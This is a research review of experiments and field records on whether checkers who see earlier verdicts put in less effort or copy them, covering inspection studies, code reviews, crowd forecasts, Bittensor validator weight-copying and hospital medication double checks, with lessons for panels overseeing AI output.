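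Cymek's 2024 study tested whether the results would hold for people with only one task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them, and tried not to mistake F for it. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each image they had uncovered and for how long. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

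In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors did not see the first inspectors' marks. Neither inspector spent significantly less time or uncovered significantly less of the image than someone working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the first and second inspectors' results were combined in pairs, the detection rate was 71%, with 3.0 false alarms per session instead of 1.6.

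In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. The researchers had scripted the marks to imitate a highly reliable inspector who then became tired or distracted. The script marked every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80. The table shows the results, with detection rates for the last 80 images only, because only these contained unmarked targets.

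| Role | Seconds per image | Area uncovered | Targets found | False alarms per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 89% | 36% | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 91% | 44% | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, marks visible | 7.0 | 87% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 98% | 67% | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. They spent 8% less time than people working alone, but that difference was not significant, nor were the differences in area and detection. Social loafing is defined by comparing people in a group with people working alone, and by that definition the experiment found none. With only 19 people in each group, however, it could detect large effects but not small ones.

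Much of the gap between the two inspectors may come from extra effort by the first. First inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks, and they took 17% longer than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The central traders in the Singapore experiment also bought more information when more people would see it. Visible verdicts may therefore make the first checker work harder as well as making the second work less.

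Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, and this was the only significant difference between them. Herding could explain it even if the second inspectors looked just as carefully. If a reliable colleague has left an area unmarked, it probably contains no target, so a second inspector has good reason to dismiss a doubtful shape there.

The last row of the table combines results from first inspectors, who found fewer than half of the targets, with results from second inspectors who didn't work with them and had instead seen a nearly perfect colleague's marks. If the second inspectors had seen the first inspectors' real marks, they would have noticed many missed targets and might have searched harder.

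### A machine as first checker

In part of Skitka's report, students who had the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18 of them. The aid still raised students' overall performance from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it was usually right. A fallible first checker can therefore make a second checker much worse at catching the first one's mistakes, even as their joint accuracy improves.

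In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked parts, scratches and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were scripted to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then to miss 5 of the last 24 defects.

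The two groups did not differ significantly in effort during the first three-quarters of the session, when the robot was perfect. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of each board and became faster with practice, going from about 19 seconds per board to 11. Their average search times remained similar in the last quarter, and both groups said that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Yet people working alone found 4.2 of the 5 defects that the robot missed, while those working with the robot found 3.3 and so missed more than twice as many.

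Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. In an earlier study of an automated assistant, participants similarly opened the information that would have revealed an error but didn't notice the error. If this explanation is right, measuring time and area would miss an important kind of loafing, just as a record that an overseer opened every page of a document would not prove that she had read it.

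The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The robot's partners may also have missed more defects because they rarely encountered unmarked ones, rather than because they were less motivated. People often overlook rare targets. By the time the robot started to miss defects, its partners had searched 240 boards with no unmarked defects, while people working alone had found dozens.

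Rarity would also fit the mammogram experiment, where targets were rare for everyone and second inspectors found about as many of the unmarked ones as people working alone. Leaving a few defects unmarked throughout the session would help separate the two explanations, because partners could stay in practice. In oversight of AI, individual feedback might help if people loaf because they trust a strong first checker, but they may need regular examples if they no longer come across errors.

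Another experiment with a robot found no measurable loafing. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. People filled similar numbers of bags and made similar numbers of mistakes in all three cases, although those working with the robot tended to report trying less hard. Filling bags is easy to measure, but participants did not check their partner's work.

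### Code reviewers who see earlier comments

Programmers who review a colleague's code can usually see what earlier reviewers have written. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested whether seeing those comments biases them. They asked 85 developers to each review one of two pieces of code. Each piece had three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. A randomly chosen half of the developers saw a comment pointing out one of those two bugs.

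In one piece of code, the comment concerned a kind of bug that reviewers don't usually look for, a missing value passed into a function. Of the developers who saw the comment, 62% found the other bug of that type, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Fewer of them found the unrelated bug (67% compared with 82%), but this difference could be due to chance. In the other piece of code, where the comment concerned a more familiar kind of bug, it made no detectable difference to either result.

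The comment that helped had told reviewers what to look for, which a bare approval doesn't do. Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments are useful reminders. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar type of bug, but the experiment can't rule out that such comments make the rest of the review worse. Only 38 developers reviewed that piece of code, so the results are compatible with anything from a large drop in the chance of finding the unrelated bug to a sizeable increase.

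A longer list of comments may narrow a reviewer's search for faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced programmers review small programs with planted faults. The programmers started some reviews from scratch, others with a review by GPT-4, and others with a review that pointed out every planted fault. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automated. Each condition included 24 reviews.

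Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, whether they started from scratch or with GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% on average, and reviewers kept most of its comments. If they had found half of the faults themselves and added those that GPT-4 found, they would have reported about 71%, assuming that they and GPT-4 missed faults independently. The 21-point shortfall could mean that reviewers searched less for themselves when they had GPT-4's review, or that GPT-4 found mostly the faults they would have found anyway.

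The locations of the comments support the first explanation. Reviewers working from scratch commented on 484 different lines of code between them, while those with GPT-4's review commented on 371 and tended to stay near the places it had mentioned. Those with the review reported more problems in total, but most of the additional ones were minor. They also spent about as much time as the others, so, as in the circuit-board experiment, people found fewer errors of their own but their time on the task showed no sign of loafing.

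Even the complete reviews didn't save significant time, because reviewers still read the comments and checked them against the code. This condition is a better guide than the GPT-4 condition to how people might work with today's more capable models. Its reviewers also reported an average of more than five further problems per program, so they didn't assume the review they were given had found everything. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own comments.

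In both experiments, reviewers saw a list of faults rather than an approval. Unlike an approval, a list shows that the earlier reviewer did some work and gives the next one something to verify. These results therefore provide little evidence about panels in which overseers see only approvals.

### Conditions that encourage loafing

A partner's record of accuracy seems to matter more than her reputation. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) gave people a routine task of checking documents for errors. People spent less time and missed more errors if they followed a highly reliable checker, but not if they followed a less reliable one. Bertović (2016) told some second inspectors that the colleague before them was highly experienced. These inspectors found as many flaws in images of a copper part as those who weren't told this, probably because both groups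 could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

An inspector learns whether her partner is reliable by seeing the partner's earlier results. Visible results may therefore lead her to put in less effort when the partner is good and keep up her effort when the partner isn't, which would be a sensible way to divide the work. This becomes a problem when a reliable partner gets worse, as the scripted inspector and the robot did. Their partners had to notice the change from a lack of marks, which could just as well have meant that there was nothing to mark.

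Knowing that someone else will check later seems to do less harm. In another of Bertović's experiments, people who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone. In both Berlin studies where people checked in turn, the first inspectors didn't reduce their effort either. These results don't support the fear that a first reviewer will leave the work to the next one, although the partners in each case were strangers who worked together only briefly.

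Loafing often grows over time, but not always. Effort fell over the session among the simultaneous monitors and among the second checkers in the chemical plant who saw a reliable partner's results. In the mammogram experiment, second inspectors kept a steady pace while everyone else sped up. Those second inspectors had only one task, and Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the plant encouraged people to reduce their effort. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, including whether a mark showed exactly where the fault was.

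Participants may loaf less in a laboratory, because they know that researchers are recording what they do. This is similar to the individual feedback that restored effort among the Berlin monitors. The sessions were also short, with at most about an hour and a half of checking, whereas a professional reviewer may check work after the same trusted colleague for years without anyone measuring how carefully she does it.

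## Experiments comparing independent and influenced crowd judgments

Researchers who study crowds usually record people's answers but not the work behind them. They want to know whether the crowd's combined answer improves when members can see each other's answers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the median guess of some 800 people at a fair was within 1% of an ox's true weight. The median can be this accurate even when few individual guesses are, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Seeing other guesses can make each person more accurate but also make their errors less likely to cancel.

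### Why averaging helps

Suppose that n people estimate the same number. Each person's error has standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. In the sum of the errors, each person contributes σ² to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

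If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If they are positively correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ². With σ = 10, the average of 25 independent estimates is typically off by 2 units. With a correlation of 0.2, it is off by 4.8, and enlarging the crowd to 1,000 people reduces this only to 4.5. Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares.

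Suppose that 25 people each make an estimate, and that seeing one another's estimates cuts each person's typical error from 10 to 8 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.2. Each person is now more accurate, but the typical error of their average rises from 2 to 3.9. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) states the general rule that influence helps the group if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

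### The Estimize experiments

Estimize is a website where financial professionals, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Its consensus is the simple average of their latest forecasts. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015. Before submitting a forecast, users could open a page showing the consensus and everyone's individual forecasts, and the site's logs recorded whether they had viewed it for more than five seconds.

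Forecasts of the same announcement were about 0.7 cents more accurate, on average, when users had looked at the page first. But when Da and Huang averaged the two kinds of forecast separately, the average of those made without looking was more accurate for 59% of announcements. This comparison is weakened because users chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have looked more often. Users also made nearly two-thirds of their forecasts without looking, so the average for that group usually included more forecasts.

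In 2015 Da and Huang worked with Estimize on an experiment that avoided both problems. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid the other forecasts and the Estimize consensus from randomly chosen users, who could still see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the closest one in time from a user who could see the full page, so that both averages contained the same number of forecasts. This gave them 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

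Users who could see the other forecasts were individually about 0.2 cents more accurate, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, which is decent evidence but much weaker.

After seeing the experiments' results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other users' forecasts from each user until they had submitted their own. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time after the change. This comparison has no control group, so other changes at Estimize or on Wall Street may explain part of the improvement.

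The individual forecasts can get better while the consensus gets worse because, for any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose a company earns 100 cents a share, and two people working independently forecast 90 and 110. Their average is exactly right. If the second person sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, she forecasts 100, which is right, but the average drops to 95. The average squared error falls from 100 to 50, but the variance of the forecasts falls further, from 100 to 25.

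The effect doesn't require the two errors to cancel, as they happened to in this example. If two people's errors are independent and have equal variance, the second person can halve the variance of her error by averaging her own estimate with the first person's. The average of their two forecasts then gives the first person's information three times as much weight as the second's, and its variance is 25% higher than if she hadn't seen the first estimate.

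No information is lost in this case, because the second forecast alone is as accurate as the average of two independent ones. An organisation could use just the last forecast if it trusted each person to have weighed the earlier ones correctly. It couldn't do the same with approvals and rejections, because they don't show how strong the evidence behind them was.

Da and Huang's estimates imply that Estimize users who had looked at the page still gave their own information about 18% more weight than was best for their individual accuracy. If they had deferred more, their own forecasts would have improved, but the consensus would probably have become worse.

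In a pilot with 13 companies, users made a blind forecast, then saw the full page and could revise. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Da and Huang treat this as strong evidence for blind forecasting. But for most of the ten companies the difference was a fraction of a cent, and for one of the two where the revised average was more accurate, it was almost three cents. Across all 13 companies, both averages were off by 22.9 cents. The pilot therefore gives little reason to stop people from seeing the full page after they have submitted their own forecast.

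### Judging in turn

Most panels of overseers give verdicts instead of estimates. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt had groups of 10 to 14 people take turns answering 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as geometry and art. In some groups, each person could see how many earlier members had chosen each answer.

On the 25 questions that most people got right by themselves, seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate. But the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases when votes were visible, compared with 179 of 200 when they were hidden.

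Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use an example with three groups of three people to explain how social influence can make more individuals right but fewer majorities right. Working independently, two people in each group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are right. When people vote in turn, the person who was wrong in each of the first two groups joins the correct majority, which changes neither group's decision. In the third group, the person who is wrong speaks first and one of the others follows, so seven individuals are now right in total, but only two majorities are.

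Frey and van de Rijt's other five questions misled most people who answered alone, and visible votes seemed to help on these. About 23 of 40 majorities were right when votes were visible, compared with 14 when they were hidden. Over all 30 questions, 183 of 240 majorities were right with visible votes and 193 with hidden ones, a much smaller gap than on the other 25 questions alone. How much visible votes hurt a panel that judges AI output may therefore depend on how often the output misleads most of its reviewers.

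Larger groups don't necessarily recover from a bad start. Frey and van de Rijt also ran an online experiment with groups of 100, which eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. The groups never corrected them on difficult questions, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), an account of the study from EUI, van de Rijt's university.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of showing people earlier answers. Its 1,707 participants gave about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions. Each participant was randomly assigned to see no other answers, the crowd's running consensus, the three latest answers or the three most confident ones. The table shows how well the crowd's combined answer did. Its middle column gives the crowd's average percentile when ranked by accuracy among people who had answered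 alone.

| What people saw | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Rank on numerical questions | Average error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 72% | 66 | 22% |
| Running consensus | 67% | 63 | 19% |
| Three latest answers | 72% | 69 | 17% |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 67 | 16% |

Simoiu and colleagues conclude that showing the running consensus makes a crowd less accurate, while the other two displays make no significant difference. On the 600 multiple-choice questions, the crowd got about 30 fewer right when it saw the consensus. The loss came from questions on which the first three people, who saw no earlier answers, had done badly. The crowd didn't recover from such a start when it saw the consensus, but it did with the other two displays. One of those shows only the latest three answers, so the bad early answers soon disappear from it.

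The numerical results are less clear than this conclusion suggests. Showing the consensus lowered the crowd's rank from 66 to 63, but also lowered its average error from 22% to 19%. Both can happen if seeing the consensus makes the crowd slightly worse on most questions but prevents huge errors on a few. An organisation that cares most about avoiding disasters might prefer to show the consensus.

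Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the influence of a first vote by adding votes at random to comments on a website similar to Reddit. Simoiu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that visible ratings biased later ones and led to herding. The experiment is evidence that an arbitrary first vote can change a crowd's verdict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) also found that songs' success became harder to predict when people could see which songs others had downloaded. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* cites the Muchnik experiment as a case where influence harmed a crowd's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of that because a comment has no correct rating.

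### Answering alone first

Other experiments have everyone answer alone, then show them the other answers and let them revise. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' estimates or the full list, and others saw nothing. Seeing the estimates drew people's answers closer together without making the group more accurate, so their agreement was a misleading sign of accuracy. As the range of answers narrowed, the true value often ended up near its edge.

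Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more favourable result with 34 groups of 40 people. When everyone was equally visible, the group's average estimate became more accurate after people saw each other's answers. When a few people were visible to everyone else, the effect depended on how accurate those few were.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, derive a formula that helps to explain the difference:

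change in the group's average = s × c × r.

Here s is the standard deviation of the initial estimates, c is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by their mean influence, and r is the correlation between influence and initial estimates. The average therefore moves only if some people have more influence than others and the more influential people tend to start with higher, or lower, estimates than the rest.

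Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people estimate 102, 120 and 138, for an average of 120. After seeing this average, the third person moves halfway towards it, to 129, while the other two don't move. The average falls to 117, closer to the true answer, because the person with the worst estimate moved. The formula gives the same change: 14.7 × 0.236 × (−0.866) = −3. If the person who said 102 had moved halfway instead, the average would have risen to 123.

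People who refuse to change their opinions are influential even when everyone is equally visible. Pilgrim and Becker cite several experiments in which more accurate people gave other opinions less weight, which would pull a group towards the truth. On Estimize, by contrast, the users whose forecasts attracted the most views were not reliably more accurate. Other users deferred more to the consensus when several of these popular users had already forecast.

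However, giving a few people most of the influence isn't always harmful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data on 2,885 people and found that the effect of concentrating influence depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. If nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 1,100, the average is 200, and following one person chosen at random would be better nine times out of ten.

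For verdicts, Yang and Grenier's model shows why it helps to answer alone first. A person's chance of being right is

(1 − w)I + wS(x),

where I is her accuracy when alone, x is the share of the others who are right and w is the weight she gives to their verdicts. The function S(x) = x²/[x² + (1 − x)²] gives a majority more pull than its size alone would justify. If I is 0.6 and w is 0.5, a large group that keeps revising ends up with 75% of its members right, wherever it starts.

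If w is 0.8, a group that starts with more than about 47% of its members right ends up with 91% right, while one that starts below that ends up with only 14% right. When everyone answers alone first, a large group will start close to 60% right and almost certainly reach 91%. When people answer in turn, the outcome depends on the first few votes, and the majority of five independent people who are each right 60% of the time will be wrong 32% of the time.

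Yang and Grenier find that on questions most people can answer alone, moderate influence improves majority decisions when people first vote independently, but harms them when people vote one after another. Very strong influence harms them in both cases. All these effects reverse on questions that mislead most people. These differences could explain why experiments with yes-or-no questions have produced conflicting results about influence.

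### Individual accuracy and shared reasons

Individuals usually become more accurate after seeing other people's answers, even when the group doesn't. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions. Their median error fell from 11.9 points to 10.0 after they saw the others' estimates, then to 9.8 after another round. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 group trials from six papers, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials. When estimates converge, the change in average individual error is always more favourable than the change in the group's error, because individuals also benefit from the reduced spread.

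In most conditions, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group became less accurate. The exception was numerical exchange in groups dominated by a few people, where members of groups that got worse improved about as often as chance would predict. Visible verdicts may therefore suit reviewers who will later make their own decisions, such as trainees, but still be bad for a panel whose votes will be counted.

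In some of these trials people saw only numbers, while in others they discussed the question by text or face to face. Individuals tended to improve in both cases, and those in discussions tended to improve even when the group got worse. Because the trials came from different experiments, comparing them can't isolate the effect of hearing reasons. Discussion can also make a group more centralised by giving talkative or persuasive people more influence.

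Reasons have a clearer advantage when others can check them. Frey and van de Rijt mention studies of problems that a whole group can solve once one member finds and explains the answer. Finding a bug in a program is often such a problem. A lone rejection might not persuade a panel that has already approved the program, but an input that makes the program crash probably would.

### Lost independence and lost effort

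These experiments provide much better evidence that visible answers reduce independence than that they reduce effort. The Estimize logs recorded which pages people viewed on the site but not how much research they did elsewhere. Users who saw the consensus may have done as much research as blind users and then given their findings less weight, which would be herding without free riding.

Users who arrived at a company's page were more likely to submit a forecast if they saw the blind version, which hid other people's forecasts until they submitted their own. This hints that seeing a consensus reduces effort, perhaps because people feel that another forecast isn't needed. But some blind users may have submitted a forecast just to see the others.

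Payment could also affect how much people copy, but the evidence conflicts. In Frey and van de Rijt's small online groups, earlier votes influenced people about a third less when their rewards depended only on their own answers than under a mixed scheme. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that self-serving incentives make people conform more.

Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, come closer to addressing effort with a mathematical model in which people gather evidence until they are confident enough to decide. The first decision counts as strong evidence for everyone else, so those who already lean the same way, however slightly, follow immediately and stop gathering evidence. The others either keep gathering evidence or, as they see more people follow, adopt that decision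 too.

People in this model decide sooner and more accurately than they would alone. The majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, but individual accuracy is highest at a limited group size. Those who remain undecided after the others have followed tend to make worse decisions later, especially in larger groups. Everyone in the model has the same confidence threshold and the same quality of evidence, and everyone knows this, whereas overseers usually have to guess each other's thresholds and evidence quality.

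## What records from working systems show

Hospitals, screening programmes and online networks have people check the same kind of work for years, and some keep detailed records, mostly of verdicts and outcomes. An outsider can often tell who copied if the verdicts are public and time-stamped, but somebody usually has to watch the checking itself to learn how carefully it was done.

### How Bittensor pays its validators

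Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays *miners* to provide AI services and *validators* to score those services. It consists of markets called subnets, each for one kind of service, such as answering prompts or translating text. Validators stake the network's currency, and *nominators* can add their own stake to a validator's in return for a share of the earnings. The network publishes all the scores so that anyone can verify the payments, so each subnet's validators are overseers who can see each other's verdicts.

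About every 72 minutes, the network combines the scores into a consensus. A miner's consensus score is the stake-weighted median, the highest score that validators with more than half of the stake have met or exceeded. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), by the network's developers, gives the payment rule in full. Each validator's scores add up to 1, and anything above the consensus doesn't count, so her total is

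T = Σ min(wᵢ, w̄ᵢ),

where wᵢ is her score for miner i and w̄ᵢ is the consensus. Her pay is roughly proportional to her stake times T, though it adjusts gradually because the network averages over several rounds.

Suppose two miners each have a consensus score of 0.5. A validator who has tested both gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The network cuts the 0.6 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.4 unchanged, so her total is 0.9. A validator who copies the consensus gets a total of 1, so he earns about 11% more on the same stake and spends nothing on testing. The first validator earns less even if her scores were right.

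Copiers can even earn more than every honest validator, because someone who repeats the median will usually be closer to it than any of them. According to *The Weight Copying Problem*, part of Bittensor's documentation, many large copiers have earned more than any single honest validator this way, but it doesn't give their number or earnings.

Other networks have similar rules. *PolyLink* (2025) describes fines for validators whose scores are too far from the median, and *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) describes larger rewards for validators whose scores are closer to a stake-weighted consensus. Both rules reward copying if validators can see or predict the consensus before they submit their scores.

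### Hiding the scores until they are old

Bittensor's main defence is commit-reveal. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (working paper, May 2024) describes the original version. A validator scores the miners, then converts her scores and a random number into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. She posts the code before a deadline. Later she posts the scores and the random number, and the network recalculates the code to check that she hasn't changed them. If the codes don't match, or if she posts nothing, her scores from the previous round stand. Without the random number, identical scores would produce identical codes, and a copier could recognise a code she had seen before.

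In this version, a validator could wait until the others had revealed their scores, then reveal her own only if that would help her. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the current version removes this choice. The software encrypts each validator's scores, and the key becomes available at a set time from Drand, an outside network that publishes random values on a schedule. Until then, nobody can open the scores, including the validator who submitted them, and the network leaves them out of its calculations.

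A copier can still repeat old scores, but she loses more the further the consensus has moved. Suppose the two miners' consensus scores shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.52 and 0.48 while the new scores are hidden. A copier who repeats the old scores gets a total of 0.98, while an honest validator who is off by 0.1, as before, still gets 0.9. Under commit-reveal, copiers earn less than honest validators only if the consensus moves further during the hiding period than honest validators typically differ from it.

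The documentation is inconsistent about whether commit-reveal prevents copying. *The Weight Copying Problem* says commit-reveal makes copying impossible, then warns that if rankings barely change, "nothing can prevent weight copying". It advises subnet owners to set tasks on which miners must keep improving. Copying does the least harm when rankings are stable, since the old scores are still roughly right. The danger is that few validators will be testing when a good miner gets worse or a better one arrives. The Berlin inspectors faced a similar problem when a reliable partner began to miss defects.

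### What the developers found

The working paper treats validation as a repeated game. In each round, a validator decides whether to evaluate the miners at a cost μ. She learns about their quality only if she evaluates them, but she reports scores either way. The paper distinguishes a lazy copier, who skips the evaluation, from an active copier, who evaluates the miners but still reports someone else's scores. Their reports can be identical, so readers of the public record can't tell them apart.

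The paper proves that honest work can beat copying under commit-reveal, but the proof uses a convenient case in which all the other validators see the result of the same coin toss. There is a new toss every round, so last round's scores are out of date half the time. If using out-of-date scores costs a copier more than ε in pay, she loses more than ε/2 per round on average, and honest work is better whenever μ is below ε/2. The proof shows that hiding scores works for some patterns of change, but not that real miners' scores change in such a way.

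To test that, the developers took recorded scores and stakes from 30 subnets and added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake, who always repeated the latest consensus she could see. They compared her pay per unit of stake with the median validator's. A ratio above 1 means that copying pays better than typical validation. If the ratio is below 1, nominators have a reason to move their stake, but the copier may still prefer to continue. If she instead delegated her stake to an honest validator, that validator would keep 18% of the earnings by default, so she gains from quitting only when the ratio falls below 0.82.

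| Hiding period needed to bring the ratio below 1 | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 8.4 hours | 6 |
| 10.8 to 15.6 hours | 7 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| None found, up to about a day | 10 |

The ratio didn't fall to 0.82 in any subnet, and Opentensor concludes that copiers would continue to exist. Even with a long hiding period, the copier earned 95% as much as the median validator in five of the subnets where hiding worked. Liu, Yu and Steeves put the cut in the copier's relative pay at 0 to 11% in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a poster from the same foundation.

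These figures probably overstate how well commit-reveal works, because they compare payments without subtracting what honest validators spend on evaluation. At a ratio of 0.95, copying is still more profitable if evaluation costs more than 5% of an honest validator's income.

The simulation also covers less than two days of data. In the July paper, the developers repeated the analysis on a three-day period that included the original data, and the hiding period needed changed in all eight subnets they reported. In one subnet, the first analysis had found no period that worked, and the second found that six hours was enough. The extra day or an unstated change in method could explain the differences, but either way a subnet owner could not safely rely on any one of these figures. The developers also say that some validators were already copying at the time, so the recorded consensus did not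 come purely from honest work.

The July paper proposes an additional penalty called liquid alpha, which changes how quickly a validator's claim on each miner's earnings builds up. In a simulation with three validators and four miners, the penalty cut the copier's pay by a quarter when one miner's quality changed sharply. When the change was small, the penalty cut her pay by only 6% at first, and after about eight rounds it was helping her.

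The developers had an interest in showing that their own remedy worked, which makes their admission that it failed in a third of subnets more believable. They have published little about what happened afterwards. The documentation, last updated in August 2026, still presents copying as a current problem and contains no new measurements. Commit-reveal is off unless a subnet's owner turns it on, and the default hiding period is then one round, or about 1.2 hours. In the 2024 simulation, that would have been long enough in five of 30 subnets.

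### Who is copying?

Outside analysts have measured Bittensor's payments more thoroughly than its copying. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025), who both work for FLock, which runs the similar network mentioned above, used 6.7 million daily account records from March 2023 to February 2025. Validators' pay correlated strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95) and less strongly with how closely they matched the consensus (about 0.50). Lui and Sun treat matching the consensus as a measure of performance and propose paying more for it to discourage copying. This would probably encourage copying instead, since copiers match the consensus most closely.

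Lui and Sun also found that the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake in a typical subnet, so a few validators may determine the consensus even if nobody copies. Mentat Minds' *Weight Copying in Bittensor* points out that copying makes this worse. If copiers hold 40% of the stake and repeat the median of everyone else's scores, a group with just over 30% of the stake can set the consensus.

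A more recent audit, FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026), compared 25 validators across 128 subnets and found that four led in 91% of subnets. Because it ranks validators only by results, it can't show whether the leaders evaluated miners skilfully or copied others' scores efficiently.

A validator who reproduces 64 published scores to several decimal places almost certainly didn't arrive at them independently. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* describes a staking firm that uses public data to separate copiers from honest validators. Cleverer copying is harder to prove. In an example from the 2024 working paper, validator A's scores follow validator B's after a short delay, and B's follow A's after a longer one, so either could be the copier. An honest validator with a slow connection can also look like a copier.

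Even proven copying isn't always free riding. Taostats' *Weight Copying*, from a site that tracks the network, explains that miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator there can't test the miners properly, and copies to earn the returns that will attract nominators. The records would look the same for a validator who could have tested the miners and chose not to.

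Inference Labs' *Proof of weights* describes software meant to provide the missing evidence of validators' work. A validator would attach a cryptographic proof that she had run the subnet's scoring procedure. The proof would document her work directly, but only if a program can do all of the scoring.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order and compares it with the prepared dose. In a *primed* check, she already knows what the first nurse concluded, for example because the first nurse read the dose aloud and asked her to confirm it.

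The most informative study is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), which followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in paediatric wards. Seven trained observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications collected the data, according to *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, from Westbrook's research centre, PCHSS. The observers could see whether a check took place and whether it was independent, which a signature on a chart would not show.

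Nurses nearly always carried out the required checks, but the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that only about 1% were fully independent. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with checks by a single nurse.

The second nurses evidently spent time checking but caught little, like the people who worked with a robot in the circuit-board experiment. The cause could be free riding, or a nurse who has just heard the expected dose may find it harder to notice a different one. The study included too few independent checks to estimate how much better they would have been.

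Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* reports in its summary that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules didn't require. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something specific to look for. She may also be more careful to begin with. The study didn't assign the voluntary checks at random, so its results can't separate these explanations.

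Interviews suggest that some staff also check weakly because they think an error is unlikely. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a researcher who observed children's wards calls primed checking "performative at best". Staff blamed a lack of people and time, but some also thought the second check was unnecessary for familiar drugs. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole check when the dose had been right for her last three shifts. She was relying on her own earlier work as much as on a colleague's. In the terms of the worked example, she thought an error was too unlikely to justify the effort, and she might have thought the same working alone.

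Watching a check can also show where it fails. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that the nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that contained the error but didn't notice it. In the other 15, the check left out that step or didn't happen. A record of outcomes alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of failure.

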